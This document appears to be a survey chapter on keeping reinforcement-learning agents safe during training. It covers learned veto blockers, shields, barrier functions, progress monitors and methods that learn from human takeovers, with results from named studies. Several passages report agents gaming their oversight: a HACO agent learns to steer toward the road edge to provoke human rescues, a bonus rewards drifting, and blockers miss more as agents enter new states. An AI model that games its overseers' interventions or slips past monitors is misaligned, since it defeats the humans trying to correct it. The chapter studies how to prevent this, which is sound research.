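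One suggested remedy is to have the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a human is there to block them. Another is to call the human only when the agent approaches dangerous or unfamiliar states, but then the program that makes the call must not miss any new danger. *UniIntervene++* lets a learned agent decide when to step in and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

### Rare attempts and small miss rates

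Even a very accurate blocker can let catastrophes through if it runs for long enough. If an agent attempts a catastrophe once every 100,000 frames, as the experienced Pong agent did, it will make 1,000 attempts over 100 million frames of training. A blocker with a 1% miss rate lets 10 of them through.

To have a 95% chance of letting no catastrophes through, a blocker would need a miss rate of about one in 20,000. Good results on a small test set are weak evidence that it is that reliable. With 120 test catastrophes, as many as the Pong blocker had for training, a blocker that misses 1% would still catch all of them about 30% of the time. Feldman and colleagues' method could guarantee a miss rate of one in 20,000, given nearly 20,000 recorded errors. At 0.8 seconds a label, collecting that many errors would take a month with a beginner agent that attempts a catastrophe every 166 observations,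 and about 50 years with an agent that attempts one every 100,000.

Lowering the threshold reduces the misses but adds false alarms, and safe actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If the blocker wrongly stops 1% of safe actions, it will block about a million of them over the same 100 million frames. The agent receives a penalty for each, so it also learns to avoid many safe actions.

The figure of 10 assumes that the miss rate stays at 1% throughout. In Road Runner it rose, because the agent moved into states where the first blocker missed far more often than at the start. A miss rate measured early in training may therefore be much lower than the rate at the end.

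## Vetoes based on predicted consequences and formal rules

A blocker that detects every catastrophe can still fail if it detects one too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the blocker first detects the danger 10 metres from a wall, the car will hit the wall at about 17 metres per second even if the blocker vetoes the accelerator and applies the brakes. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent.

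A program can prevent some accidents only by refusing actions while the machine can still reach safety. The program can learn to predict an action's consequences, or an engineer can work out in advance which actions are safe from a description of the machine and its surroundings.

### Blockers that look ahead

A dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues combined one with a blocker in two small grid games, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into fire or water. The agent explored at random for 50 episodes to train the model, then used the model to plan for another 150. At each step it generated random sequences of actions, predicted the reward for each, and took the first action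 of the best one. A conventional learning agent started with the successful runs and trained for 1,000 more episodes. A person vetoed dangerous actions for up to the first 1,000 steps, then the blocker took over.

| Agent | Catastrophes, fire game | Catastrophes, water game |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 162 | 188 |
| Conventional with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start with blocker | 7 | 22 |

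The full system cut catastrophes by 96% in the fire game and 88% in the water game, but only the planner looked ahead. The blocker still judged one action at a time, and it benefited from the model mainly because the planner gave it better training examples.

In a separate test on the water game, the blocker trained on 1,000 of the planner's steps caught every dangerous action. The agent still ended up in the water 22 times, so the test probably overstated how reliable the blocker would be in use. Its precision was 81%, so 19% of its vetoes were unnecessary. Together with its overall accuracy of 89%, this implies that nearly half the test actions were dangerous and that the blocker vetoed about one in five safe actions. A blocker trained on the conventional agent's steps vetoed about two in five safe actions. With 2,000 labelled steps, the planner's blocker made no errors on the test.

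*Look Before You Leap* puts the prediction into the veto itself. Before the agent acts, the system of Xu, Liu and colleagues runs the agent's current policy forward for $C$ steps in four learned dynamics models. Four blockers, each trained from a different starting point, then score every predicted step. The system averages the scores and takes the worst step:

$$p=\max_{1\le k\le C}\ \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\,B_i\big(\hat s^{\,j}_{k-1},\hat a^{\,j}_{k-1},\hat s^{\,j}_{k}\big),$$

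where $B_i$ is the probability of catastrophe according to blocker $i$, and $\hat s^{\,j}$ and $\hat a^{\,j}$ are the states and actions predicted with model $j$. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, a planner replaces the agent's action with one that leads away from the danger.

The researchers tested this with a puck that had to reach a target without touching a barrier. In one version, the puck could stop within a single step, and the system looked one step ahead. In the other, the puck had a top speed of 0.025 and a maximum acceleration of 0.002, so it needed about 13 steps and a distance of about 0.15 to stop. At top speed it covers that distance in six steps, so a look-ahead of ten steps leaves some margin. The 2017 blocker scheme, adapted to this task, protected the puck that could stop within one step but not the one that took longer. The look-ahead system nearly eliminated catastrophes with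 both. It also had fewer catastrophes than the 2017 scheme on a simulated arm and two tasks with a four-legged robot, though the researchers show those results only as graphs.

Looking ahead also makes labelling easier. The overseer only had to mark when the agent was in a forbidden area, without judging which earlier actions had made that unavoidable. Labelling took about a tenth of a second per label, and three to five hours per task. The system can also avoid some needless vetoes by letting an agent approach the barrier if the agent's own policy is about to turn it away.

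The look-ahead distance has to suit the machine, and the researchers set it by hand for each task. A longer look-ahead creates more chances for a false alarm. If each predicted step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step check would raise one on almost 10% of safe decisions. This may be one reason the thresholds are high, between 0.96 and 0.99, whereas Saunders and colleagues started with a very low one. Any errors in the dynamics model also carry forward from one predicted step to the next.

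### Risk critics and recovery policies

A network can also learn to estimate the danger ahead without simulating each step. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a risk critic, which resembles a Q-value but adds up future violations of a safety rule instead of rewards:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\Big].$$

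Here $c$ is 1 when a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at its first violation. If the critic's value for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead of the task policy. The recovery policy learns only to reduce risk, and the task policy only to earn reward.

The discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and the threshold together determine how far ahead the system reacts. In one navigation task they were 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of $0.8^5\approx0.33$ and triggers recovery, whereas one six steps away has a risk of 0.26 and does not. An uncertain collision has to be closer to trigger recovery.

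When the recovery policy acts, the training data pair the task policy's original proposal with the result of the recovery action. The task policy learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a safer state, perhaps further from the goal. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task. Unlike Saunders and colleagues' agent, it receives no penalty for dangerous proposals and so has less incentive to stop making them, which means the recovery policy must remain active.

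The critic needs examples of violations before the agent starts. For the real-robot experiment, the researchers repeatedly steered a surgical robot's arm toward the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which were violations. Collecting examples this way is acceptable when the obstacles are plastic, but it could not be done with pedestrians.

Thananjeyan and colleagues' method achieved a ratio of completed tasks to violations 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times as high on the real robot, where they ran each method three times. They also checked whether the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. In a simulated maze and a task of lifting one block without toppling the others, it was active in 83% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the risk but recovery failed or began too late. The researchers suggest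 using the critic to call a human in such cases. On the real robot, however, the recovery policy was inactive at every violation, so the critic would not have alerted a human.

### Shields built from a specification

A shield is a program that blocks any action that would break a written rule, or make it impossible to obey the rule later, under a stated model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

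The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve can add up to $3\times2=6$ litres before it can close, and there may be no outflow during that time. The level can therefore rise from 93 to 99, but from 94 it could reach the forbidden 100. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it can open again. If a blocker waited until the tank was about to overflow, the valve might already be locked open.

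To find these limits automatically, the researchers treat the problem as a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an opponent chooses the worst flow the model allows. The algorithm starts from the forbidden states and works backward, marking every state from which the opponent can force a violation. The shield then permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked state whatever the opponent does. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second.

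Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never allows a violation as long as the real environment stays within the model. If the valve let in 3 litres a second, more than the model allows, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank. Their construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the controller, so the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

They also prove that the shield blocks as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model would then lead to a violation. But the real environment may be less dangerous than the model allows, so the shield can veto harmless actions, and a cruder model leads to more of these vetoes. For example, if the inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 95 would be harmless, but the shield would still forbid it.

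The vetoes did not slow learning. Agents with shields did at least as well as agents without them in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game. In *Seaquest*, though, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the game's memory. A robot with a camera would have to estimate such quantities, and the proof does not cover errors in those estimates.

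The shield treats the agent as a black box. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with building the rules into the policy's training, which engineers must repeat whenever the rules change. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that permits only actions proved safe in a formal model. The model has continuous quantities, so its states cannot all be listed as they can in the tank's game.

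### Control barrier functions

A shield says yes or no to each action, but a driver approaching a wall can brake by any amount. A control barrier function, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey in detail, suits such continuous commands. It is a formula $h(x)$ that is positive when the machine is safely inside a permitted region and zero at the edge. A filter then requires

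$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\kappa h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the pilot's command breaks this condition, the filter carries out the closest command that satisfies it.

For the car, the distance to the wall cannot itself serve as $h$, because the brakes have a limit. Ames and colleagues describe how to build a barrier from a fallback manoeuvre, in this case braking as hard as possible. The barrier is then the distance that would remain after an emergency stop:

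$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

with $d$ the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $b$ the maximum braking. If the car accelerates at $a$ (negative when braking), then $\dot h=-v(1+a/b)$, and the condition becomes

$$a\ \le\ b\Big(\frac{\kappa h}{v}-1\Big).$$

With $b=5$, $\kappa=0.5$ per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
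|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

The filter leaves the driver in full control if they are already braking harder than the limit. Otherwise, it applies the brakes gradually from 80 metres. A larger $\kappa$ delays the braking. With $\kappa$ at 5 per second, the driver can hold a steady speed until the car is 44 metres away, but braking then has to build up much more sharply.

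The guarantee depends on an accurate formula for the car's motion. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 80 metres to stop. The filter would first require braking just inside 80 metres, too late to avoid the wall. A half-second delay at this speed uses up another 10 metres. The same condition gives some protection against small errors, because it pushes the machine back toward the safe region if noise has carried it outside, but it cannot undo a collision.

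Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, removed the need for a formula by learning the barrier from a racing simulator. Their safety value is

$$Q(x,u)=\min\big\{g(x),\ \max_{u'}Q(x',u')\big\},$$

where $g$ is the current safety margin, $x'$ is the state that follows action $u$, and $u'$ is the next action. With an ordinary Q-value, a fast lap can make up for a brief trip off the track. This one keeps only the smallest margin that the best possible driving from here could achieve, so nothing afterwards can make up for leaving the track. The price is that safety now depends on how well a network has learned this value.

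A conventional filter does nothing until the last moment and then overrides the driver completely. In a study with 83 drivers, Oh and colleagues found that their smoother filter was at least as robust, and that drivers felt more comfortable and more in control with it.

Barriers also help with the obstacle problem in blending, where the average of two safe commands can be dangerous. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter after the blend, when the system calculates the robot arm's joint movements. In simulation and in a virtual-reality study, the arm spent less time violating the safety limits and stayed further from obstacles. A barrier can stop a robot from hitting a post, but it does not select a route around it.

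The assistance may also be faulty. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) applies the filter to the assistance system's commands. In simulations of four kinds of fault, the filter kept the simulated pilot's workload and tracking accuracy close to their unassisted levels. It also limited the pilot's gains when the assistance worked properly.

### Replacing actions when progress stalls

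An agent can be perfectly safe and still waste hours, for example by repeatedly pressing a memory module against the edge of its slot. In robot training, a person usually has to notice this and steer the arm free. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, handed most of this work to a program. It estimates a value $V$ that rises from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion, and then calculates

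$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the progress expected at each step, $\Delta V$ is the actual change, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. If the expected progress is 0.02 and the value has been stuck at 0.3 for five steps, the score is $0.7\times5\times0.02=0.07$, ignoring the discount. Using the trend prevents the program from reacting every time the value is briefly low, as it often is while a robot adjusts its grip. The first factor makes the program less sensitive near the end, however. Stuck at 0.9, the robot would score only 0.01, and insertion tasks often go wrong in the last few millimetres.

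A network predicts this score during training. When the score is high enough, the program searches a memory of earlier failures for the most similar one and steers toward a good state that the robot reached later in that run. On five real tasks, the robot succeeded in 88% of test attempts, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a method in which a person makes all the corrections. The takeover fraction during training fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, a reduction of 57%. The reported 8.6% gain in success is relative, and with 20 test attempts per task the seven-point difference could be due to chance, whereas the reduction in human effort is much clearer.

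On two of the tasks, removing the memory did not change how accurately the trigger detected problems, but it lowered success from 95% to 85% because the robot no longer had a good place to return to.

*UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that keeps learning as the robot improves. The scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a task-specific program that can, for example, reopen the gripper and try again. It receives a small penalty for using the controller or the program. Because it might still never choose the policy if the other two are reliable, the system regularly runs the policy without help and lengthens these trials when they go well.

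| Method | Average success | Takeover fraction in training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL (recovery from one demonstration) | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| *UniIntervene* | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The ring-moving task took the longest to train, at 131 minutes. The person steered for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate on the same task, the person would have steered for 51 minutes. Takeover rates are comparable only within a study, since HIL-SERL needed a person for 30.5% of the steps when wiping a whiteboard in the earlier study and 63.11% in the later one.

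Programs other than the learning policy controlled an average of 56.04% of training steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed the task-specific program. Choosing among the controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the learned scheduler. The takeover fraction does not include the effort of preparing the task-specific program.

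Both systems keep the human as a backstop. They need one because a value that measures progress can rise steadily while the arm swings toward someone's hand. In *UniIntervene++*, the remaining takeovers came mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states.

### What each kind of veto needs and misses

| Kind of veto | What it needs | What it can miss | Harmless actions it may stop |
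|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead blocker | Human labels and a learned dynamics model | Danger beyond the look-ahead, or where the model is wrong | Those followed by a wrongly predicted catastrophe |
| Risk critic with recovery policy | Recorded violations | Unfamiliar hazards, and situations it recognises but can't escape | Risky-looking actions that would have turned out well |
| Shield | A written rule and a cautious model | Anything outside the rule or the model | Those that are dangerous only in the model's worst case |
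| Control barrier function | A safety margin and, usually, equations of motion | Wrong equations, delays and unmeasured obstacles | Late but still safe manoeuvres |
| Progress monitor | Successful and failed runs, and a way to recover | Fast progress toward danger | Slow but useful work |

Few of these studies report how often their systems block harmless actions. Prakash and colleagues' test gives an estimated rate of one in five for a lightly trained blocker. *UniIntervene*'s trigger had an F1 score of 0.882, which reflects both false alarms and misses. If the two were equally common, about 12% of its interruptions would have been unnecessary, and it would have missed about 12% of the stalls.

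The barrier's design causes its needless corrections. In the braking example, a driver could safely hold a steady speed until 40 metres from the wall, but the filter starts braking at 80. A program learning to drive loses a little time to this, but a racing driver who meant to brake at 45 metres can no longer take the corner as planned.

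## Learning from human takeovers

A takeover shows a learning agent both what to avoid and what to do instead, while a veto shows only what to avoid. Suppose a learner is driving toward a parked car, and its human supervisor grabs the wheel, steers into the next lane and hands back control once the road is clear. The intervention suggests that the learner did something wrong, and the steering shows how to get around the parked car. It also leaves the learner's car safely on the road, so the learner can keep practising from there instead of restarting after a crash.

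A takeover can mislead the learner in three ways. The person may react late, when the learner is already correcting its mistake, or may steer clumsily. If the car then reaches its destination, the training process may credit the learner's bad driving for a success the person caused. The methods below differ mainly in which of these errors they guard against.

### Copying the recovery

The simplest approach is to train the program to imitate what the person does during a takeover. A program trained only on good driving has no examples of the positions its own mistakes lead to, so a small error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. Kelly and colleagues' method, HG-DAgger, supplies those examples by adding the human's recoveries to the earlier demonstrations and retraining the program on all of them.

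In Kelly and colleagues' driving task, the program started with 10,000 steps of ordinary human driving and added up to 2,000 steps of recoveries in each of five rounds. In the last round, it needed so little rescuing that the recoveries fell short of 2,000 steps. On a real car weaving between simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road in the first 5,000 recorded steps. The older DAgger method had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six road departures. They warn that this is too little driving to prove much.

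HG-DAgger doesn't train the policy on the learner's actions before a takeover, so the policy gets no direct signal that those actions were bad.

### Human-AI Copilot Optimization

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) introduced HACO, a method that learns from both the human's actions and the agent's. It needs no reward from the environment. The only feedback it uses is the timing of the human's takeovers and the actions the human takes during them.

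Training data come from a mixture of two drivers. If $\pi_n$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_h$ the human's, the policy that actually drives the car is

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\big(1-I(s,a)\big)+\pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s),$$

where $I(s,a)$ is 1 if the human would reject action $a$ and 0 otherwise, and $G(s)$ is the probability that the agent picks an action the human would reject. Say the agent, approaching a parked car, steers around it 70% of the time and drives straight on the other 30%. The human rejects driving straight on and always steers around. The mixture then steers around the car with probability $0.7+1\times0.3=1$. The recorded driving is perfect, although the agent alone would crash three times in ten.

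HACO learns Q-values from these data in two ways. At every takeover step, training lowers the value of the agent's proposed action $a^n$ and raises the value of the human's action $a^h$, by minimising

$$I(s,a^n)\,\big[Q(s,a^n)-Q(s,a^h)\big].$$

The second part is a Q-learning update without the reward. It pulls the value of each action toward the discounted value of what the agent would do next, so high values at takeovers spread backward to the steps that led to them. A further term encourages the agent to explore whatever the human permits by favouring varied actions.

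The third ingredient is a cost for causing a takeover:

$$C(s,a^n)=1-\frac{a^n\cdot a^h}{\lVert a^n\rVert\,\lVert a^h\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two commands, each made up of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the commands point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A separate value function adds up the expected future costs, and the agent's policy maximises the Q-value minus this total.

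HACO penalizes the agent only at the first step of a takeover, because the agent's action at that step triggered the takeover. But people react late, so the agent may already be steering back by the time the driver grabs the wheel, and a flat penalty would punish that correction. HACO instead bases the penalty on the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the human's, so the penalty is almost zero when the two match.

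The cosine also doesn't depend on how strong a command is. If the agent brakes gently when the human brakes as hard as possible, the takeover cost is zero, since both commands point in the same direction. The takeover cost therefore can't lower the value of the gentle braking, though the first part of the training still can.

#### Results

Li and colleagues trained HACO in a driving simulator on 50 road scenes with traffic and obstacles, then tested it without human help on 50 others. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove for 8,316 of them. The closest conventional alternative was soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a penalty for collisions. Another alternative, Intervention Weighted Regression, imitates takeovers as HG-DAgger does but gives them extra weight.

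| Driver | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Test success | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Soft actor-critic with penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 | 2.38 |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |

HACO had about 1/92 as many violations in training as soft actor-critic, mostly because it trained for 1/33 as long. The human also made practice somewhat safer, with 1.0 violations per thousand steps for HACO and 2.8 for soft actor-critic. Once trained, HACO was no safer than soft actor-critic, and both were much less safe than the human expert.

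One person supervised each run. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times but ran each of the two imitation methods that used takeovers only once, so HG-DAgger's very low score could partly reflect one person's habits or an unlucky run. They attribute the score to HG-DAgger not giving extra weight to a small number of important recoveries.

In a second simulator with camera-like input, HACO reached a success rate of 0.35 after 8,000 steps, while another conventional algorithm took 500,000 steps to reach the same rate. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and HACO's agents picked up this habit from them, driving slowly and often giving way at junctions.

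### Provoked takeovers

When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road. In training, the person took the wheel every time and steered the car back. When tested without the person, the agent left the road and completed none of the routes.

HACO gives the human's actions high Q-values, and the backward updates pass part of that value to whatever came before them. Heading for the edge reliably leads to a human action, so it acquires a high value too. The Q-values are accurate in a sense, but they describe the agent and the human driving together. The agent doesn't need a model of the person or a plan to exploit them. An ordinary learning rule produces this behaviour whenever takeovers are valued more highly than competent driving.

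The form of the cost also matters. With a flat cost of 1 for each takeover, the agent never left the starting point in the tests. Li and colleagues think mistimed penalties prevented it from learning which actions were at fault. Staying put may also have been the surest way to avoid a penalty. Each ablation ran only once, so the exact scores of zero matter less than the mechanism, which follows from the training objective.

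In another single run, the person took over less often but for longer each time, and test success fell to about 0.40. HACO applies its cost at the first step of each takeover, so frequent short corrections gave the agent more of these signals.

### Rewarding the takeover but not its cause

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a bonus for being taken over, despite the problems described above. The agent also has an ordinary task reward, usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise. With a reward this sparse, it may explore for hours before earning anything. The human's corrections point it toward places worth exploring, and the bonus makes it more inclined to choose actions like the human's there.

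To stop the bonus from rewarding the mistake that preceded it, Q-OIL trains two critics, which are networks that estimate Q-values. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus $b$ at takeover steps but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\leftarrow r+b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{takeover}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

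Suppose the bonus $b$ is 0.5, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and there is no task reward nearby. A robot gripper drifts away from a cup for two steps, and then the person takes over. With a single critic, the takeover step is worth 0.5. Once the agent has learned to choose the person's action there, the drifting step before it is worth 0.45 and the one before that about 0.41. Drifting then has a higher value than any action that doesn't lead to a takeover. With two critics, the takeover step is still worth 0.5 to the policy, but both drifting steps are worth 0 because the task critic leaves out the bonus and so can't pass it back to earlier steps.

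Teegavarapu and colleagues show the single-critic failure in a 20-by-20 grid, where the bonus spread to all the visited squares and the agent got stuck. When they varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success rate hardly changed, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

The bonus should also fade without a schedule. As the agent improves, people take over less, so fewer of the steps it trains on carry a bonus. A small imitation term stays on throughout. Because neural networks give similar values to similar situations, some of the bonus spreads to steps that resemble takeovers. The researchers count on this to guide exploration, but it might also raise the value of unwanted behaviour.

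On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL had a 10–50% higher success rate than competing methods and needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that need both arms. In these two tasks, the competing method differed only in lacking the bonus and the second critic, so the comparison isolates the effect of those two additions.

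| Task | Success, rival | Success, Q-OIL | Takeover fraction, rival | Takeover fraction, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 test episodes per method and is hard to attribute to chance in testing. The pouring result comes from only ten per method, with seven successes against three. In a simulator, four people each supervised six methods on two tasks, and Q-OIL again performed best.

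### How far to trust the correction

Q-OIL treats the human's action as a hint because the researchers found that corrections were often poor. They recorded eight people supervising simulated robots, who usually stepped in after progress had stalled, and compared each human action with the best one available. After a typical correction, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action. The ratio was 1.9 for demonstrations given from the start of a task, because doing the job from the beginning is easier than rescuing a robot from an awkward position. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

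HG-DAgger assumes the opposite. It trains the agent to reproduce every correction, so a hesitant human produces a hesitant robot.

#### Letting the outcome judge

HIL-SERL, the method whose human labour *UniIntervene* was built to reduce, holds the agent less closely to the human's actions. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) start with 20 to 30 demonstrations and train a classifier to recognise success from camera images. The agent receives a task reward only when it succeeds. The system stores human corrections in two collections of experience, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training. The agent's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each collection, so corrections appear more often than their number would suggest. But the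 agent doesn't have to copy them. If it finds a faster way to insert a memory card, for example, that method receives a higher value.

HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in every test on tasks that included inserting computer parts, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. The imitation baselines, mostly HG-DAgger with a comparable amount of human help, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. HIL-SERL's policies took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 seconds for the baselines. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, and the takeover fraction fell to zero during training.

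Corrections were essential for some tasks but unnecessary for others. When the researchers replaced them with ten times as many demonstrations, success fell from 100% to 48% on memory insertion and to zero on the car dashboard task, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan. The same method fell well short of 100% on the tasks in the *UniIntervene* studies, and it failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed in Q-OIL's tests with people supervising simulated robots.

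Judging actions by the task reward brings back the problem of credit, because a robot's fumble can be credited with the success that follows a human rescue. Luo and colleagues advise supervisors against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because the value estimates then become too high, especially early in training. Q-OIL's second critic stops its bonus from raising the value of earlier actions, but the task reward can still raise it.

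*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes up to ten of the agent's steps before each takeover, about a second of movement, and trains the critic to rank them below a reference action learned from successful human runs. The human can also mark a state as beyond rescue, which gives that state the value of a run that never succeeds.

Their method learns which actions are close to what humans have done in each situation. Within that region, the agent can choose the highest-value action with no penalty for differing from the human. Outside it, the critic rates every action below the reference action, with lower ratings for actions farther away. On five real tasks, the robot first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and finished with success rates between 91.7% and 100%.

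#### When the human needs time to adjust

Corrections are likely to be worse on a machine that is hard to operate. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator uses motion capture and a virtual-reality headset to control a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The operator usually takes over when the robot is close to failing, but must first match its posture and cannot feel what its hands touch. Even skilled operators begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing the failing movement.

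The method therefore splits each rescued episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It deducts 1 point for every step and 500 for a failure. In a rescued episode, it applies the 500-point penalty at the end of the adjustment rather than at the moment of takeover, so the value function treats the adjustment as part of the failure and only what follows as recovery.

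It also gives more weight to the better outcomes in its data. Suppose similar situations led to a return of −100 half the time and −500 the other half. An ordinary value estimate would be the average, −300. If outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate is −140, much closer to the return from a good recovery. The robot then learns to prefer actions that compare well with this higher estimate, whoever performed them.

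Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of rescued episodes, did worse on both tasks than the robot had before any corrections. The robot's movements under HG-DAgger were often hesitant, as expected from copying the adjustment stage.

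The evidence that the timing of the penalty matters is weaker. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reportedly lowered success from 80% to 50%, but that test also lengthened the critic's look-ahead period. The longer period alone lowered success to 65%, so the timing accounts for the remaining 15 percentage points, or three erased marks in 20 trials.

A driver holding a steering wheel can correct a car almost at once, which helps explain why copying the driver worked reasonably well in Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger task. An operator who needs several seconds to find the robot's hand provides much worse training data. Trust in corrections should probably depend on the controls as well as on the person.

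### Who decides when the human takes over

In all of these methods, a person watches the agent and decides when to step in. Kelly and colleagues note that this makes HG-DAgger unsuitable wherever a human can't recognise and react to danger quickly enough. In one HIL-SERL task, a robot whips a single block out of a Jenga tower too fast for a person to correct the movement, so the researchers supplied 30 demonstrations instead.

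Watching also requires one person per robot. The robot can instead signal for help, which frees the person to do something else but works only if the robot can detect when it needs it.

One possible warning signal is disagreement between networks. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same driving data and measured how much the networks' commands differed, which they called doubt. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of the takeovers. Cars that started where doubt was below the threshold had about one twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started where it was above. The researchers used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but the result suggests that a machine can detect some of the situations it will handle badly.

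#### Asking on a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that disagreement alone isn't enough to decide when a robot needs help. A robot may have seen a hundred rings threaded onto a peg and still fumble the next one, because the last centimetre allows little error. *ThriftyDAgger* therefore also estimates risk, defined as 1 minus the discounted probability that the robot will finish the task from where it is. The robot asks for help if either disagreement or risk is too high.

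The user chooses a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at the level that only 1% of previously visited states exceed. Since there are two thresholds, requests can reach about 2%. In the peg task, they came to 1.15% for disagreement and 0.79% for risk.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. The machine may have chosen better moments for takeovers than a person who knew the task, but some of the improvement may have come from more human data. In successful training episodes, the person supplied about 42% of the actions with ThriftyDAgger and 17% with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's budget limits the number of requests but not the length of the takeovers, which end only when the robot's risk is below its usual level and its commands agree with the person's.

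The advantage was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, and the human supplied slightly fewer actions. Participants also played a card-matching game between requests, which they could not do under HG-DAgger because they had to watch the robots constantly.

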